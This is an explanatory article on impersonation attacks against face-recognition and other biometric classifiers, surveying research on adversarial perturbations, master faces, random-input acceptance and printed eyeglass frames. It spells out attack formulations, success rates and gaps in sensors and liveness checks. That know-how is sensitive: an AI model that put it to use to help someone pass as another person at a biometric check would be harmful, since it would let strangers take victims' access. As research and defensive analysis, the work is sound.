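# Impersonation attacks on AI classifiers using imitated input samples

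## What an impersonation attack on a classifier is

In an impersonation attack, someone gives a trained classifier an input that imitates a chosen person or class, so that the classifier assigns it to that person or class. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to label its inputs. It might name the person in a photo, identify the author of a piece of code, or mark a file as benign or malicious. Organisations use classifiers to unlock phones, check travellers at borders, approve payments and filter network traffic, where a wrong label can give one party access or trust that belongs to another.

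### From a face at a door to a decision

An office building might use a face check at its door. On her first day, an employee named Anna stands in front of a camera, and the software computes a list of numbers from her picture. It stores this list, called her template, under her name. From then on, she taps her card on a reader and looks into the camera, and the lock opens or stays shut.

In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) divide face verification into six stages. The camera supplies an image, and a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step turns and scales the face until the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions, and a processing step evens out differences in pose, lighting and expression. A neural network then converts the face into an embedding, the list of numbers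 by which the system represents it, and a matching step compares that embedding with the template. The early stages can substantially affect accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

During training, engineers adjust the network until two pictures of one person give embeddings that lie close together and pictures of different people give embeddings that lie far apart. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, if one pictures each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions:

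s(x, t) = e(x) · m(t) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖m(t)‖)

Here x is the new picture, e(x) is its embedding, and m(t) is the template of the claimed person t. The score s(x, t) is 1 when e(x) and m(t) point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The lock opens if the score reaches a threshold τ that the operator has chosen. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.60, Anna scores 0.78 on an ordinary morning and the lock opens. When she arrives in a scarf and new glasses, she scores 0.57 and has to ring the bell. A colleague who borrows her card scores 0.12, so the lock stays closed.

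That last comparison uses only two lists of numbers and a cut-off. Unless the designers have added a separate check on where the picture came from, equal scores give the same result whether e(x) came from Anna in person, a photograph of her or a pattern that resembles nobody. So an attacker who wants to pass as Anna looks for an input x, other than her living face, for which s(x, Anna) ≥ τ.

Because the card supplies a name, this door performs verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a sample belongs to a claimed identity. Without the card reader, the software would have to perform identification, a one-to-many comparison of the face with every stored template to find out whose it is. That would help an attacker who only wants to get inside, because the imitation could match any employee's template instead of Anna's in particular.

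### Two error rates, and what they leave out

Operators describe such a system by two error rates at a given threshold τ. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor samples that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine samples that it rejects. Raising τ lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections, so an operator who gets complaints from people locked out may lower τ and let in more strangers as a result. False acceptances are more likely in identification, where the system compares each sample with many templates. Suppose a stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely matching any one template, and the door compares each face with 1,000 templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the stranger matches at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

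Both rates are usually measured on people who are not trying to deceive anyone, which limits what an operator can learn from them about attacks. Garcia-Ceja, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles*, trained a classifier to recognise 55 people from a day of wrist movement, reduced to 24 hourly averages. The classifier's true positive rate was 0.63, so it missed the right person on roughly 37% of days. Its true negative rate was 0.99, so it attributed only about 1% of other people's days to any given user.

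The 0.99 score is weak evidence of security because it mostly reflects the number of people the classifier chooses from. If 37% of days get a wrong name and the wrong names spread evenly over the 54 other people, each person receives about 0.7% of everyone else's days. A program that picked one of the 55 names at random would score 0.98. The classifier that scored 0.99 also accepted purpose-built imitations of most of its users. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary impostors covers only accidental matches, so an operator cannot use it to tell how often a deliberate imitation would get through.

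### How surveys classify the attack

Machine learning security researchers mostly classify attacks by when the attacker intervenes and what the attacker wants. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates inputs to a trained model. Model inversion recovers private data from a model's outputs, and model extraction copies the model itself. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) divides attacks into these four categories. It also mentions printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer impersonate someone else, but it has no separate category for impersonation.

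*A Survey on Security Threats and Defensive Techniques of Machine Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) classifies attacks on machine learning models. According to the summary in Analytics India Magazine's *ML Models Are Prone To Security Threats. Here are Some Defensive Techniques*, poisoning belongs to the training phase, while the common threats to a model in use are inversion and "spoofing", which includes evasion and "impersonate" attacks.

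Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) make the same division in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They define spoofing as inserting made-up data to change a model's outcome to the attacker's advantage. In evasion, the attacker wants to escape detection, while in impersonation, the attacker covertly pretends to be the victim, submits samples as if the victim had generated them, and so gains the victim's access.

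Garcia-Ceja and colleagues, who cite the Liu survey, list "impersonate attacks" as a class beside adversarial examples, model extraction, membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data) and data extraction. They define an impersonate attack as one in which the attacker generates a biometric profile to pass as "some other predefined person". This definition is a little too narrow, because one of their two examples is program code that researchers rewrote to look like another programmer's work, which few people would call a biometric profile.

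Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish obfuscation, in which an attacker tries to avoid verification, from impersonation, in which the attacker seeks verification as a different, legitimate user. At Anna's door, the obfuscating attacker would want a false rejection and the impersonating attacker a false acceptance. This is the clearest contrast in any of these surveys. But Kilany and Mahfouz limit both kinds to changes in the picture too small for a person to notice, and list masks, eyeglasses and replayed videos separately as "spoof attacks". That makes their definition narrower than the ordinary meaning of impersonation, which includes getting through the door in a mask of Anna's face.

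*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to an official taxonomy of attacks on AI. Impersonation is not one of its main classes. For predictive AI, which includes classifiers, those are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, according to the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies. According to CADE's news summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, NIST gives attacks on face recognition as real-world cases of evasion, so impersonating someone to a face recognition system would fall under evasion.

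Much of this disagreement comes from the word "evasion", which has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, evasion means escaping detection, and impersonation is its counterpart. In the broad sense, evasion is any manipulation of inputs that causes an already trained model to make a mistake, and impersonation is one kind of evasion. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, a thesis on face recognition and malware detection, uses both senses within a few lines. It calls its methods "evasion attacks" and then describes eyeglasses that let a wearer either evade recognition or impersonate someone.

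The broad use is better to keep because it already contains a precise distinction. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, separates error-generic evasion, in which any wrong label satisfies the attacker, from error-specific evasion, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction. If f_j(x) is the classifier's confidence that x belongs to class j, an attacker whose true class is k carries out an error-generic attack by finding an x for which some other class scores above f_k(x). An impersonator with target t needs f_t(x) to exceed the score of every other class. This is harder, and Kilany and Mahfouz call targeted attacks more complicated.

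With only two classes, the distinction between evasion and impersonation disappears. A malware detector outputs "malicious" or "benign", so a malicious file that escapes the first label automatically receives the second. This probably explains why Toreini and colleagues name malware detection as a target of evasion and, a few sentences later, of impersonation. A file that resembles benign software still differs from one that the detector labels "benign" only because it has learned little about that kind of input. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) argues that the more tightly a detector's boundary encloses the legitimate samples, the more the attacker has to mimic the legitimate class, which may be impossible for a file that must still carry a working exploit.

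Attacks also differ in whether the attacker starts from an existing input. An adversarial example is an existing input that the attacker alters, usually slightly, so that the model gives it a wrong label. For instance, the attacker might change some pixels in their own portrait. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues introduced the term "impersonator example" for an input that the attacker synthesises from scratch and that never had a class of its own. Both can be used for an impersonation attack, but they need different defences because an impersonator example has no original to compare it with.

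ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, has an entry called *Impersonation*. It covers social engineering, in which the attacker poses as a trusted executive, colleague or supplier to persuade a human to do something.

### What "misclassifying real samples" can mean

Some accounts suggest that impersonation attacks make a system misclassify real data. Toreini and colleagues write that the injected samples lead to a "different classification outcome than the original data", which could mean the attacker's data or the victim's.

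The real sample may be the attacker's own. Suppose face recognition software correctly finds no match between a photo of Mark, the attacker, and Anna. Mark then alters the photo, and the software reports a match. The altered photo is an ordinary adversarial example, an imitation made from a real sample that now gets a different label. The software still treats Anna the same way when she arrives at the door each morning.

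Suppose instead that the original data are Anna's, and that after Mark's attack the door refuses her. Mark's imitation cannot cause this by itself. The decision depends on the picture, the network's weights, the template and the threshold. If the system keeps no trace of the imitation, everything but the picture stays the same, and Anna's face later gets exactly the score it would have got without the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes this assumption in its definition of evasion attacks, in which the classifier is fixed and the attacker cannot change it or its parameters.

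Anna is harmed only if something carries over from eight to nine. The system may learn from the imitation, for instance by blending accepted samples into her template, or the operator may react to the fraud by locking her account or raising the threshold. Any claim that imitations harm the classification of a victim's genuine samples therefore has to describe what carries over, or else it is either wrong or about altered samples.

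### Six conditions that decide whether an attack is practical

An attack that works in a laboratory may fail at Anna's door. Whether it works there depends on what the attacker knows about the model, whether they can query it, what data they have about the victim, who controls the channel through which samples arrive, how permissive the threshold is, and whether a person is watching.

Papers report the attacker's knowledge of the model more consistently than any other condition. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, which for Kilany and Mahfouz include its architecture, parameters, gradients and defences. The gradients are the most useful of these because they show which way to change each pixel to raise the score. A black-box attacker knows none of this and sees at most the model's outputs. Authors draw the boundary differently, and Toreini and colleagues call an attacker white-box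 even if they know only part of the model or its parameters. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe a semi-white-box setting, in which the attacker uses full access once to train a generator of adversarial images and then no longer needs it.

Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that attackers have white-box access in practice, since designers seldom disclose their models' parameters. Keeping parameters secret offers limited protection, however, because an attacker can build a substitute model, craft an input against it, and rely on transfer, where an input made for one model also works on another. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* found that attackers could evade popular kinds of classifier with high probability using only a copy learned from a small surrogate dataset.

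The term "black-box" does not specify how much query access an attacker has. Some attackers can submit thousands of inputs and see a confidence score for each, some see only the final label, and others get no response before the one attempt that counts. *Adversarial Imitation Attack* (2020) distinguishes score-based attacks from decision-based attacks, which use only labels and so require less information. At the door, a display reading "match 0.57" would let Mark find out whether his last adjustment helped, whereas from a red light he learns only that he has failed again. Any limit on the number of attempts also matters. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues call their setting black-box because their attacker did not know what type of classifier was in use, but the attacker could query it repeatedly, saw the scores, and knew that each input consisted of 24 numbers between 0 and 1.

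An attacker may also need data about the victim. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that face images are far easier to collect online than fingerprints or iris scans. They are explaining why face recognition had so much training data, but the same abundance helps anyone who wants pictures of a particular employee. Some attacks don't need these pictures, and can use confidence scores instead if the system returns them.

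The fourth condition is control of the capture channel. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a genuine sensor a fake, such as a photograph, mask or replayed recording. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts fabricated data into the stream behind the sensor, and the system treats it as a live capture. Researchers who edit the pixels of an image file and pass it straight to the model implicitly assume that the attacker can inject data. Mark cannot send a file to the matching software at Anna's door unless he first gains access to the wiring or the network. Without that access, he can hold something up to the camera, but a perturbation too faint to see would have to survive printing, lighting and the lens.

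Designers respond with liveness detection, a set of checks that a sample comes from a live person and was captured at the time of the check. The matching step cannot replace these checks, because a classifier that labels a photograph of Anna "Anna" is correct. The system fails when it accepts the photograph as a live person at the door.

A lower threshold makes it easier for any imitation to pass. An imitation that scores 0.55 fails at τ = 0.60 but passes at τ = 0.50, so a success rate means little unless the paper also gives the threshold or the corresponding false acceptance rate. Some classifiers have no threshold and return the best-matching name for every input. To fool one of these, an attacker needs an input that resembles Anna more than it resembles anyone else on the list, even if the resemblance is slight.

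More kinds of imitation can work when no person is watching or listening. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues cite earlier research in which short artificial signals got high scores from a speaker recognition system, although any listener would have noticed at once that they were not human speech. Kilany and Mahfouz write that attackers on face verification often bypass the human operator who would check how the image was taken. A guard at the door would stop someone holding up a photograph and might well stop someone in a mask, but would not notice a perturbation designed to be invisible to people.

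## Why a classifier accepts an imitation

Finding an input that scores at least τ against Anna's template is a search problem with two common forms. In the first, the attacker starts from an existing input x, such as Mark's own portrait, and adds a change d of limited size:

find d such that s(x + d, t) ≥ τ and ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. In the second form there is no original, and the attacker searches the whole set X of possible inputs for the one with the highest score:

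x* = arg max s(x, t), over all x in X

For a face system, X might contain every possible image of a given size, including images that show no face. The attacker can stop once the score reaches τ, even if a higher score is possible. The first form yields adversarial examples and the second yields impersonator examples. The attacker can search by following the network's gradients or by trial and error, as in genetic search.

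### What the limit on the change stands for

The matching software receives x + d as a single picture and has no access to x, so ε plays no part in its decision. The limit represents a constraint from outside the classifier on how large the change can be. In image research, the constraint is usually that a person might notice the picture looks odd. For a malware author, it is that the file must still run, which is hard to express as a distance. If no such constraint applies, the attacker can drop the limit, and the first form becomes the second.

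Suppose Mark's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to Anna's template, and the threshold is 0.5. These cosines correspond to angles of about 84 and 60 degrees, so his embedding has to turn by about 24 degrees. If all embeddings have length 1, the straight-line distance to the nearest acceptable point is 2 sin(12.1°), or about 0.42. Suppose also that the embedding never moves by more than 0.2 for each unit of change in the picture. Then Mark must change the picture by at least 0.42 / 0.2 = 2.1 units.

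Whether 2.1 units is a large change depends on the picture. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1 and ‖d‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, Mark reaches 2.1 units by changing every number by 2.1 / √37,632, or about 0.011. That is roughly 3 steps on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale, which few people would notice. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect if they all move the embedding in the same direction. But 2.1 is only a minimum, because 0.2 is the maximum rate and most changes will move the embedding less. The guarantee also covers only changes to this one portrait, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who uses the second form.

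### Copying the representation of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a barely visible change can make a network represent one image almost as if it were another. They took a source image, such as a car, and an unrelated guide image, such as a dog. They then searched for a picture I that solves

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², with no colour value in I more than δ away from the source

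where φ(I) is the list of numbers that the network computes for I at a chosen internal layer. Their usual δ was 10 out of 255. They chose it to keep the change hard to see, and acknowledged that a cap on each colour value is not the best available measure of what people notice. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, earlier methods had worked on a network's final outputs, while this one works on its intermediate layers. The networks in the experiment classified objects and scenes, so there were no identities or thresholds. Still, φ does the same job as the embedding e in a face system, and an attacker there would put the victim's template in the place of the guide.

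The main measurements come from a late layer, with 4,096 numbers, of the image classifier Caffenet. The distance to the guide's representation fell to an average of 32% of its original value with δ = 5, and to 12% with δ = 10. Although the search never used class labels, in a test of 100 random pairs with δ = 10, Caffenet assigned the guide's class to 95% of the altered images and the source's class to none. On other networks, 97% to 100% of the altered images received the guide's class. The researchers could not see the guide in any of the altered natural images.

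The copied representations also looked ordinary. For 71 of 100 pairs on Caffenet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. A detector that looks only for unusual representations is therefore likely to miss such images.

The structure of deep networks seems to be part of the cause. When Sabour and colleagues replaced Caffenet's trained weights with one kind of random weights, the altered image's distance from the guide at the same layer still fell to 12% of the original. The results did not support the simpler explanation that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. When they planned the change using a linear approximation of the network, the distance never fell below about 80% of the original.

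These results may not generalise far. The largest experiment covered more than 20,000 pairs but used only 20 source images. The method often failed on low-resolution images and handwritten digits unless the researchers raised δ until traces of the guide became visible. Impersonation also transferred poorly to other networks, which misclassified 54% of the altered images on average but usually did not give them the guide's label. An impersonator needs the victim's label, so most of these errors would help only an attacker who wants to avoid recognition.

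### Why a low false acceptance rate can hide a large acceptance region

The attacker in that experiment has something to copy. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) studies an attacker who has never seen the victim's data and submits random numbers. The false acceptance rate does not measure how often this attacker succeeds, so the attacker may succeed more often than that rate.

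Anna's acceptance region is the set of all inputs that the system accepts as Anna. The false acceptance rate is the chance that an ordinary sample from another person falls inside this region. The region's volume, as a share of the space of all possible inputs, is the chance that a uniformly random input falls inside it. Ordinary samples fill only a tiny part of that space, so the false acceptance rate is a poor guide to the region's volume.

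Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single feature that ranges from 0 to 1. All of the user's samples lie below 0.5, everyone else's lie above it, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. The classifier makes no errors on either group, but it accepts half of all random inputs between 0 and 1.

They then rebuilt 16 systems by combining four biometrics (gait, touchscreen swipes, face and voice) with four types of classifier. They set each system to its equal error rate, where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and submitted a million random feature vectors per user. Nine of the 16 systems accepted random vectors more often than samples from other people. The worst was a face system built on a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It accepted 78% of random vectors, despite an equal error rate of 3%. One voice system accepted only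 1% of random vectors overall but nearly all of them for one user.

The accepted vectors did not resemble the victims. In the face data, a user's own samples filled on average about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the feature space, so a random vector had practically no chance of landing among them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the acceptances to the empty space between people's samples. Training penalises a classifier only for mislabelling the examples it has, so it can assign either label where there are none. They tested this explanation by adding noise vectors, labelled as impostors, to the training data. The random forest's acceptance of random face vectors fell from 78% to 0%, while its equal error rate stayed at 3%. After this change, 14 of the 16 systems accepted random vectors less often than samples from other people.

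Attackers often can't submit feature vectors directly, so the researchers also sent images of random coloured pixels through the face system's feature extractor. The random forest accepted 2% of these images. Another classifier accepted 9% of them, compared with 1% of random vectors. Adding noise vectors to the training data did little to stop the images, so the researchers had to train on features from random images as well. An operator therefore has to test each point at which an attacker could insert data.

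Unlike these 16 systems, which learn a boundary between a user and other people, Anna's door compares a new embedding with her template. Zhao and colleagues tested a matcher of this type on synthetic data, and it accepted almost no random vectors, although its equal error rate was higher. Acceptance is this low because, in 512 dimensions, less than 1 in 10³⁰ of all directions lie within 60 degrees of a given template, so a random embedding would almost never open Anna's door.

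This does not make the door safe, because attackers search among pictures, and a tiny region of embeddings may be easy to reach from almost any picture, as Sabour and colleagues found for object classifiers. If face embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, only about 1 in 10³⁰ pairs of strangers would match, yet operators commonly choose thresholds at which 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 do. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that this happens because face embeddings crowd into parts of the sphere. An attacker who knows where they crowd can aim for many people at once.

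### Samples that match many people

Suppose a sample has a chance p of matching any one template. It fails to match that template with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, it fails against all N templates with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000 templates, this gives the 63% chance that a stranger gets through the door without a card reader. With 100 templates, the chance is about 10%.

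The independence assumption is doubtful, because some people are more easily mistaken for others. In biometrics, a wolf is someone who easily passes as other people, and a lamb is someone who is easy to impersonate (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022, *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*). Suppose one stranger in ten is a wolf with a 1% chance of matching each template, and the other nine never match any. The average p is still 0.001, but a stranger picked at random now matches at least one of 1,000 templates only about 10% of the time, because only wolves can match and they almost always do. The formula therefore overstates the danger from random strangers and understates the danger from an attacker who can find or build a wolf.

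Researchers first built artificial wolves for fingerprints and called them MasterPrints. Terhörst and colleagues explain that MasterPrints exploit the small sensors in devices such as smartphones, which record only part of a finger and so have less detail to tell people apart. The first MasterPrints were templates, and a later group used a neural network to produce fingerprint images.

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, applied the idea to whole faces. They replaced the victim's score in the second form of the search with the number of people the picture matches, and searched among the outputs of a neural network that generates realistic faces. They used one photo each of 5,749 people, fitting a face to 4,038 and testing it on the other 1,711. Their best single face matched 17% to 22% of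 the test group, depending on the recognition model. For two of the three models they had set the false acceptance rate to about 0.1%, so the best faces for those models matched roughly 170 times as many people as an ordinary face would. Nine faces together matched 44% to 64% of all 5,749 people, but this result is weaker because they fitted the faces to the same people they counted.

The same work shows that an attack can become much less effective when embeddings are turned into pictures. For one model, nine points in the embedding space were close enough to match 92% of the people. When a trained network turned these points into pictures, a face detector found a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2% of people.

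Terhörst and colleagues doubted that master faces would work on newer systems. They tested the published images from two research groups against six more recent recognition models, at thresholds where 0.1% of ordinary impostor comparisons match. On average, each image matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, and its scores looked like those of ordinary impostors. They also argued on theoretical grounds that if every identity is well separated from every other, the number of identities that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number that fit around one master face grows much more slowly. The largest share of identities that a master face could match then becomes negligible at the number of dimensions that real systems use. They calculated this for 3 to 10 dimensions, extrapolated to 128 and 512, and advised readers to treat the results only as orders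 of magnitude.

The experiment is good evidence that old master faces don't transfer to newer models. It can't show whether someone could make new ones for those models, and the theoretical argument assumes there is none of the crowding that master faces exploit. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), Shmelkin's group did extend its method to some more recent models, a more racially diverse dataset and 3D faces.

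Paik and colleagues tested the open question under tight limits. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim, gets 5 to 30 attempts and sees only whether each one succeeds. But the attacker can buy access to the same commercial face comparison service that the target system uses, and can use it to learn where faces cluster. At a threshold where 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers match, five faces tailored to Amazon's service matched 0.14% of the images in one dataset, compared with 0.05% for five random faces. Against an open-source model the figures were 0.44% and 0.05%. The largest improvement, 9.5-fold, came at a stricter threshold where the rates were only 0.076% and 0.008%, so a few matches more or less would change the ratio considerably.

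These results mostly reconcile the two sides. Master faces still beat random guessing when the attacker can tailor them, but by a much smaller margin than the first results suggested. Faces that Paik and colleagues made for a different model did worse against Amazon's service than tailored ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in some cases worse than random faces. This fits what Terhörst and colleagues found about transfer. Newer models also seem much harder to attack than the ones Shmelkin and colleagues used, which dated from 2009 to 2017. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of a modern model, five faces matched only 2% to 3% of the images at a false match rate of 0.1%.

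A small margin can matter a great deal in identification. Paik and colleagues put their success rates into the formula above in place of p. With 1,000 people enrolled, the 0.14% success rate for Amazon's service becomes a 76% chance of matching at least one of them, compared with 39% for five random faces. The calculation assumes independent templates, and they did not run the attack on an identification system.

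A master face doesn't have to look like the people it matches. The faces tailored to Amazon's service looked like white men, but they also matched women and people who were not white. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) combined master faces with the first form of the search by starting from a photo of Albert Einstein. This produced nine pictures that all looked like him but matched different groups of people. Together, the nine pictures matched more people than Shmelkin's nine faces.

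### What the mathematics leaves out about real sensors

Both forms of the search assume the attacker can choose the input x exactly. At Anna's door, Mark can choose only a physical object p, such as a printed photo. The camera, lighting and processing software turn it into a picture c(p), and Mark needs s(c(p), Anna) ≥ τ. Each attempt produces a slightly different picture because the angle or the light changes. The calculated minimum change of 2.1 units applies to the picture that reaches the network, so it doesn't establish whether any printed photo would produce that change, or how often.

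The experiments on random inputs and master faces also omit this step. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already bypassed the sensor. Their random images contained no face to align, so they skipped face alignment. A system that first checks for a face might have rejected these images before they reached the classifier. Paik and colleagues tested only digital images. They reported false match rates, which measure only the matching step, because false acceptance rates also reflect the rest of the system. Shmelkin and colleagues suggested that animating a master face might defeat liveness detection, but they did not test this.

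## Face recognition experiments with altered images and worn objects

Most experiments on face impersonation assume the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Some researchers feed the altered picture straight to the network. Others print the change or apply it as make-up and stand in front of a camera, which is much harder.

### How a gradient attack changes a portrait

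Suppose again that Mark's portrait scores 0.1 against Anna's template and the threshold is 0.5. Mark runs the portrait through his copy of the network and calculates the gradient. This is a list that gives, for each of the picture's 37,632 numbers, how fast the score would rise if that number went up slightly. One backward pass through the network produces the whole list, so he doesn't have to test the numbers one by one. He then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the score:

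x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient, α is the size of the step, and sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each number. The clip operation keeps every number within the range of valid colours and no further from the original than Mark allows.

In a made-up example, each step changes the colour values by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the entries of the gradient have an average size of 0.0005. The first step raises the score by about 37,632 × 0.0005 / 255, or 0.07. If the gradient stayed the same, six steps would take the score from 0.1 to just above 0.5 without changing any colour value by more than 6. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so Mark recalculates it after every step and stops when the score passes the threshold.

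Some systems have no templates and instead give a probability for each person they were trained to recognise. The attacker raises p_t, the probability of the victim's name, usually by minimising −log p_t(x + r), where r is the change to the picture x. This attacker doesn't need a photo of the victim, because the network's weights already contain what it learned about her in training. Against a system like Anna's door, which uses templates, Mark needs a photo of Anna or her template to know which embedding to aim for.

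In *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, Sharif (2019) tried the name-based version on VGG-Face, a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. He picked 20 of them as attackers, assigned them random victims, and allowed changes anywhere on the face. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel of the face. But printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the changes themselves, so they were too small to reproduce on paper or skin.

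### Eyeglass frames that survive printing

Sharif and three colleagues published a way around this problem in 2016, and Sharif's thesis describes it in detail. They limited the change to a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the picture. The frames' colours could change as much as necessary, because people expect glasses to have a colour. The team printed the pattern on glossy paper and stuck it to real frames for about $0.22 a pair.

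The calculation also had to change. A pattern that works on a single photo may fail when the wearer turns slightly, so the attacker takes a set X of photos of themselves and looks for one pattern r that works on all of them. During the search, the program shifts and rotates the frames a little at random, because real glasses slip. The attacker minimises

Σ −log p_t(x + r) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), with the sum over all photos x in X

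TV(r), the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches, which a camera captures better than sharp speckles. NPS(r), the non-printability score, is high when the pattern uses colours that the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of these two terms relative to the main goal. Printers also distort the colours they can produce, so the team measured this distortion and corrected for it. Calculating one pattern took up to about four and a half hours on a 2015 laptop.

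When the researchers drew the frames onto photos digitally, impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts on the 2,622-person network. It succeeded every time on two smaller networks they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people. Sharif suggests that with more people in the system, other identities lie between the attacker and the victim, and the altered picture gets stuck on one of them.

For the physical test, three team members wore printed frames in front of a camera: a 41-year-old white man, a 24-year-old South Asian woman and a 24-year-old Middle Eastern man (Sharif). Each tried to impersonate one randomly chosen victim on each of the two smaller networks. The table's last column includes only photos in which the victim's probability also passed a threshold, 0.85 for the 10-person network and 0.90 for the 143-person network.

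| Attacker | People in network | Victim | Photos labelled as victim | Labelled as victim and above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | The 24-year-old man | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

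The thresholds were reasonable. At a threshold of 0.85, the smaller network accepted 92.31% of genuine photos and no ordinary impostors. At 0.90, the larger network accepted 92.01% of genuine photos and 0.4% of impostors.

Sharif notes that a success rate of one in six might be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts. That holds only if the system has no threshold, because a threshold reduces the success rates of both weak pairs to zero. He suggests that other pairs might have done better with more work on the pattern, but the six results show that an attacker can't count on impersonating a particular victim. The attempt to impersonate Clive Owen was weak even though the attacker wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. He had also needed the larger frames to avoid being recognized as himself. He was the only team member who wore glasses in the training photos,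 and Sharif suspects that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

The attackers had full knowledge of the network and could test patterns on it as often as they liked. They needed no photos of their victims. They had to face a real camera, but they did so at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows. There was no liveness check. The team designed the frames to look plausible to bystanders but did not test them on a guard.

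The thesis extends this work with a second neural network that learned to generate frames that resemble real designs and also fool face recognition. Sharif reports that these attacks tolerated much larger changes in lighting. For impersonation, he recorded how many victims each attacker had to try before one worked. The success rates therefore describe pairs that suited the attack, which is useful to an attacker who wants to get in as anybody but not to one who needs to impersonate a particular person.

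### What changed after the eyeglass experiments

Face recognition has improved since then. In a comparison by Kilany and Mahfouz, VGG-Face, trained on 2.6 million photos of about 2,600 people, scored 98.95% on a standard test of matching face pairs. ArcFace, a later model trained on 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people, scored 99.83%, reducing the error rate from 1.05% to 0.17%. Higher accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't necessarily make a system harder to attack. But newer systems more often compare embeddings than choose from a short list of names, and an attacker can't fool a system that compares embeddings just by matching the target better than the other nine people on a list.

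Printed frames also did badly in a later test on a larger network. In *ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an attacker wore them in photos given to a network trained to recognise 2,622 people, and the network identified none of the photos as the victim. Sharif had physically tested only networks with up to 143 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frames, because An and colleagues photographed the attacker from several angles and the original method assumed a nearly frontal view, although a camera at a door would also record people from several angles. An and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

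The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) also notes that flat accessories can be detected by anti-spoofing checks and work less well on commercial systems. The eyeglass results are best read as the first good evidence that a worn object can make a system misidentify the wearer as a chosen person, but they provide little evidence of how often this would work on a system installed today.

### Which attackers can impersonate which victims

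The uneven results in Sharif's table raise the question of how much the choice of attacker and victim matters. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) studied this on a large scale in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, again with VGG-Face. They asked whether an arbitrary attacker can impersonate an arbitrary victim without changing the picture so much that people notice.

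Their attacker knows the whole network and can change every pixel of a digital photo. The program adds small changes in the direction of the gradient and stops as soon as the network gives the victim's name. The researchers then measured how far the altered picture x′ was from the original x:

σ = √( (1/M) · Σ (x_i − x′_i)² )

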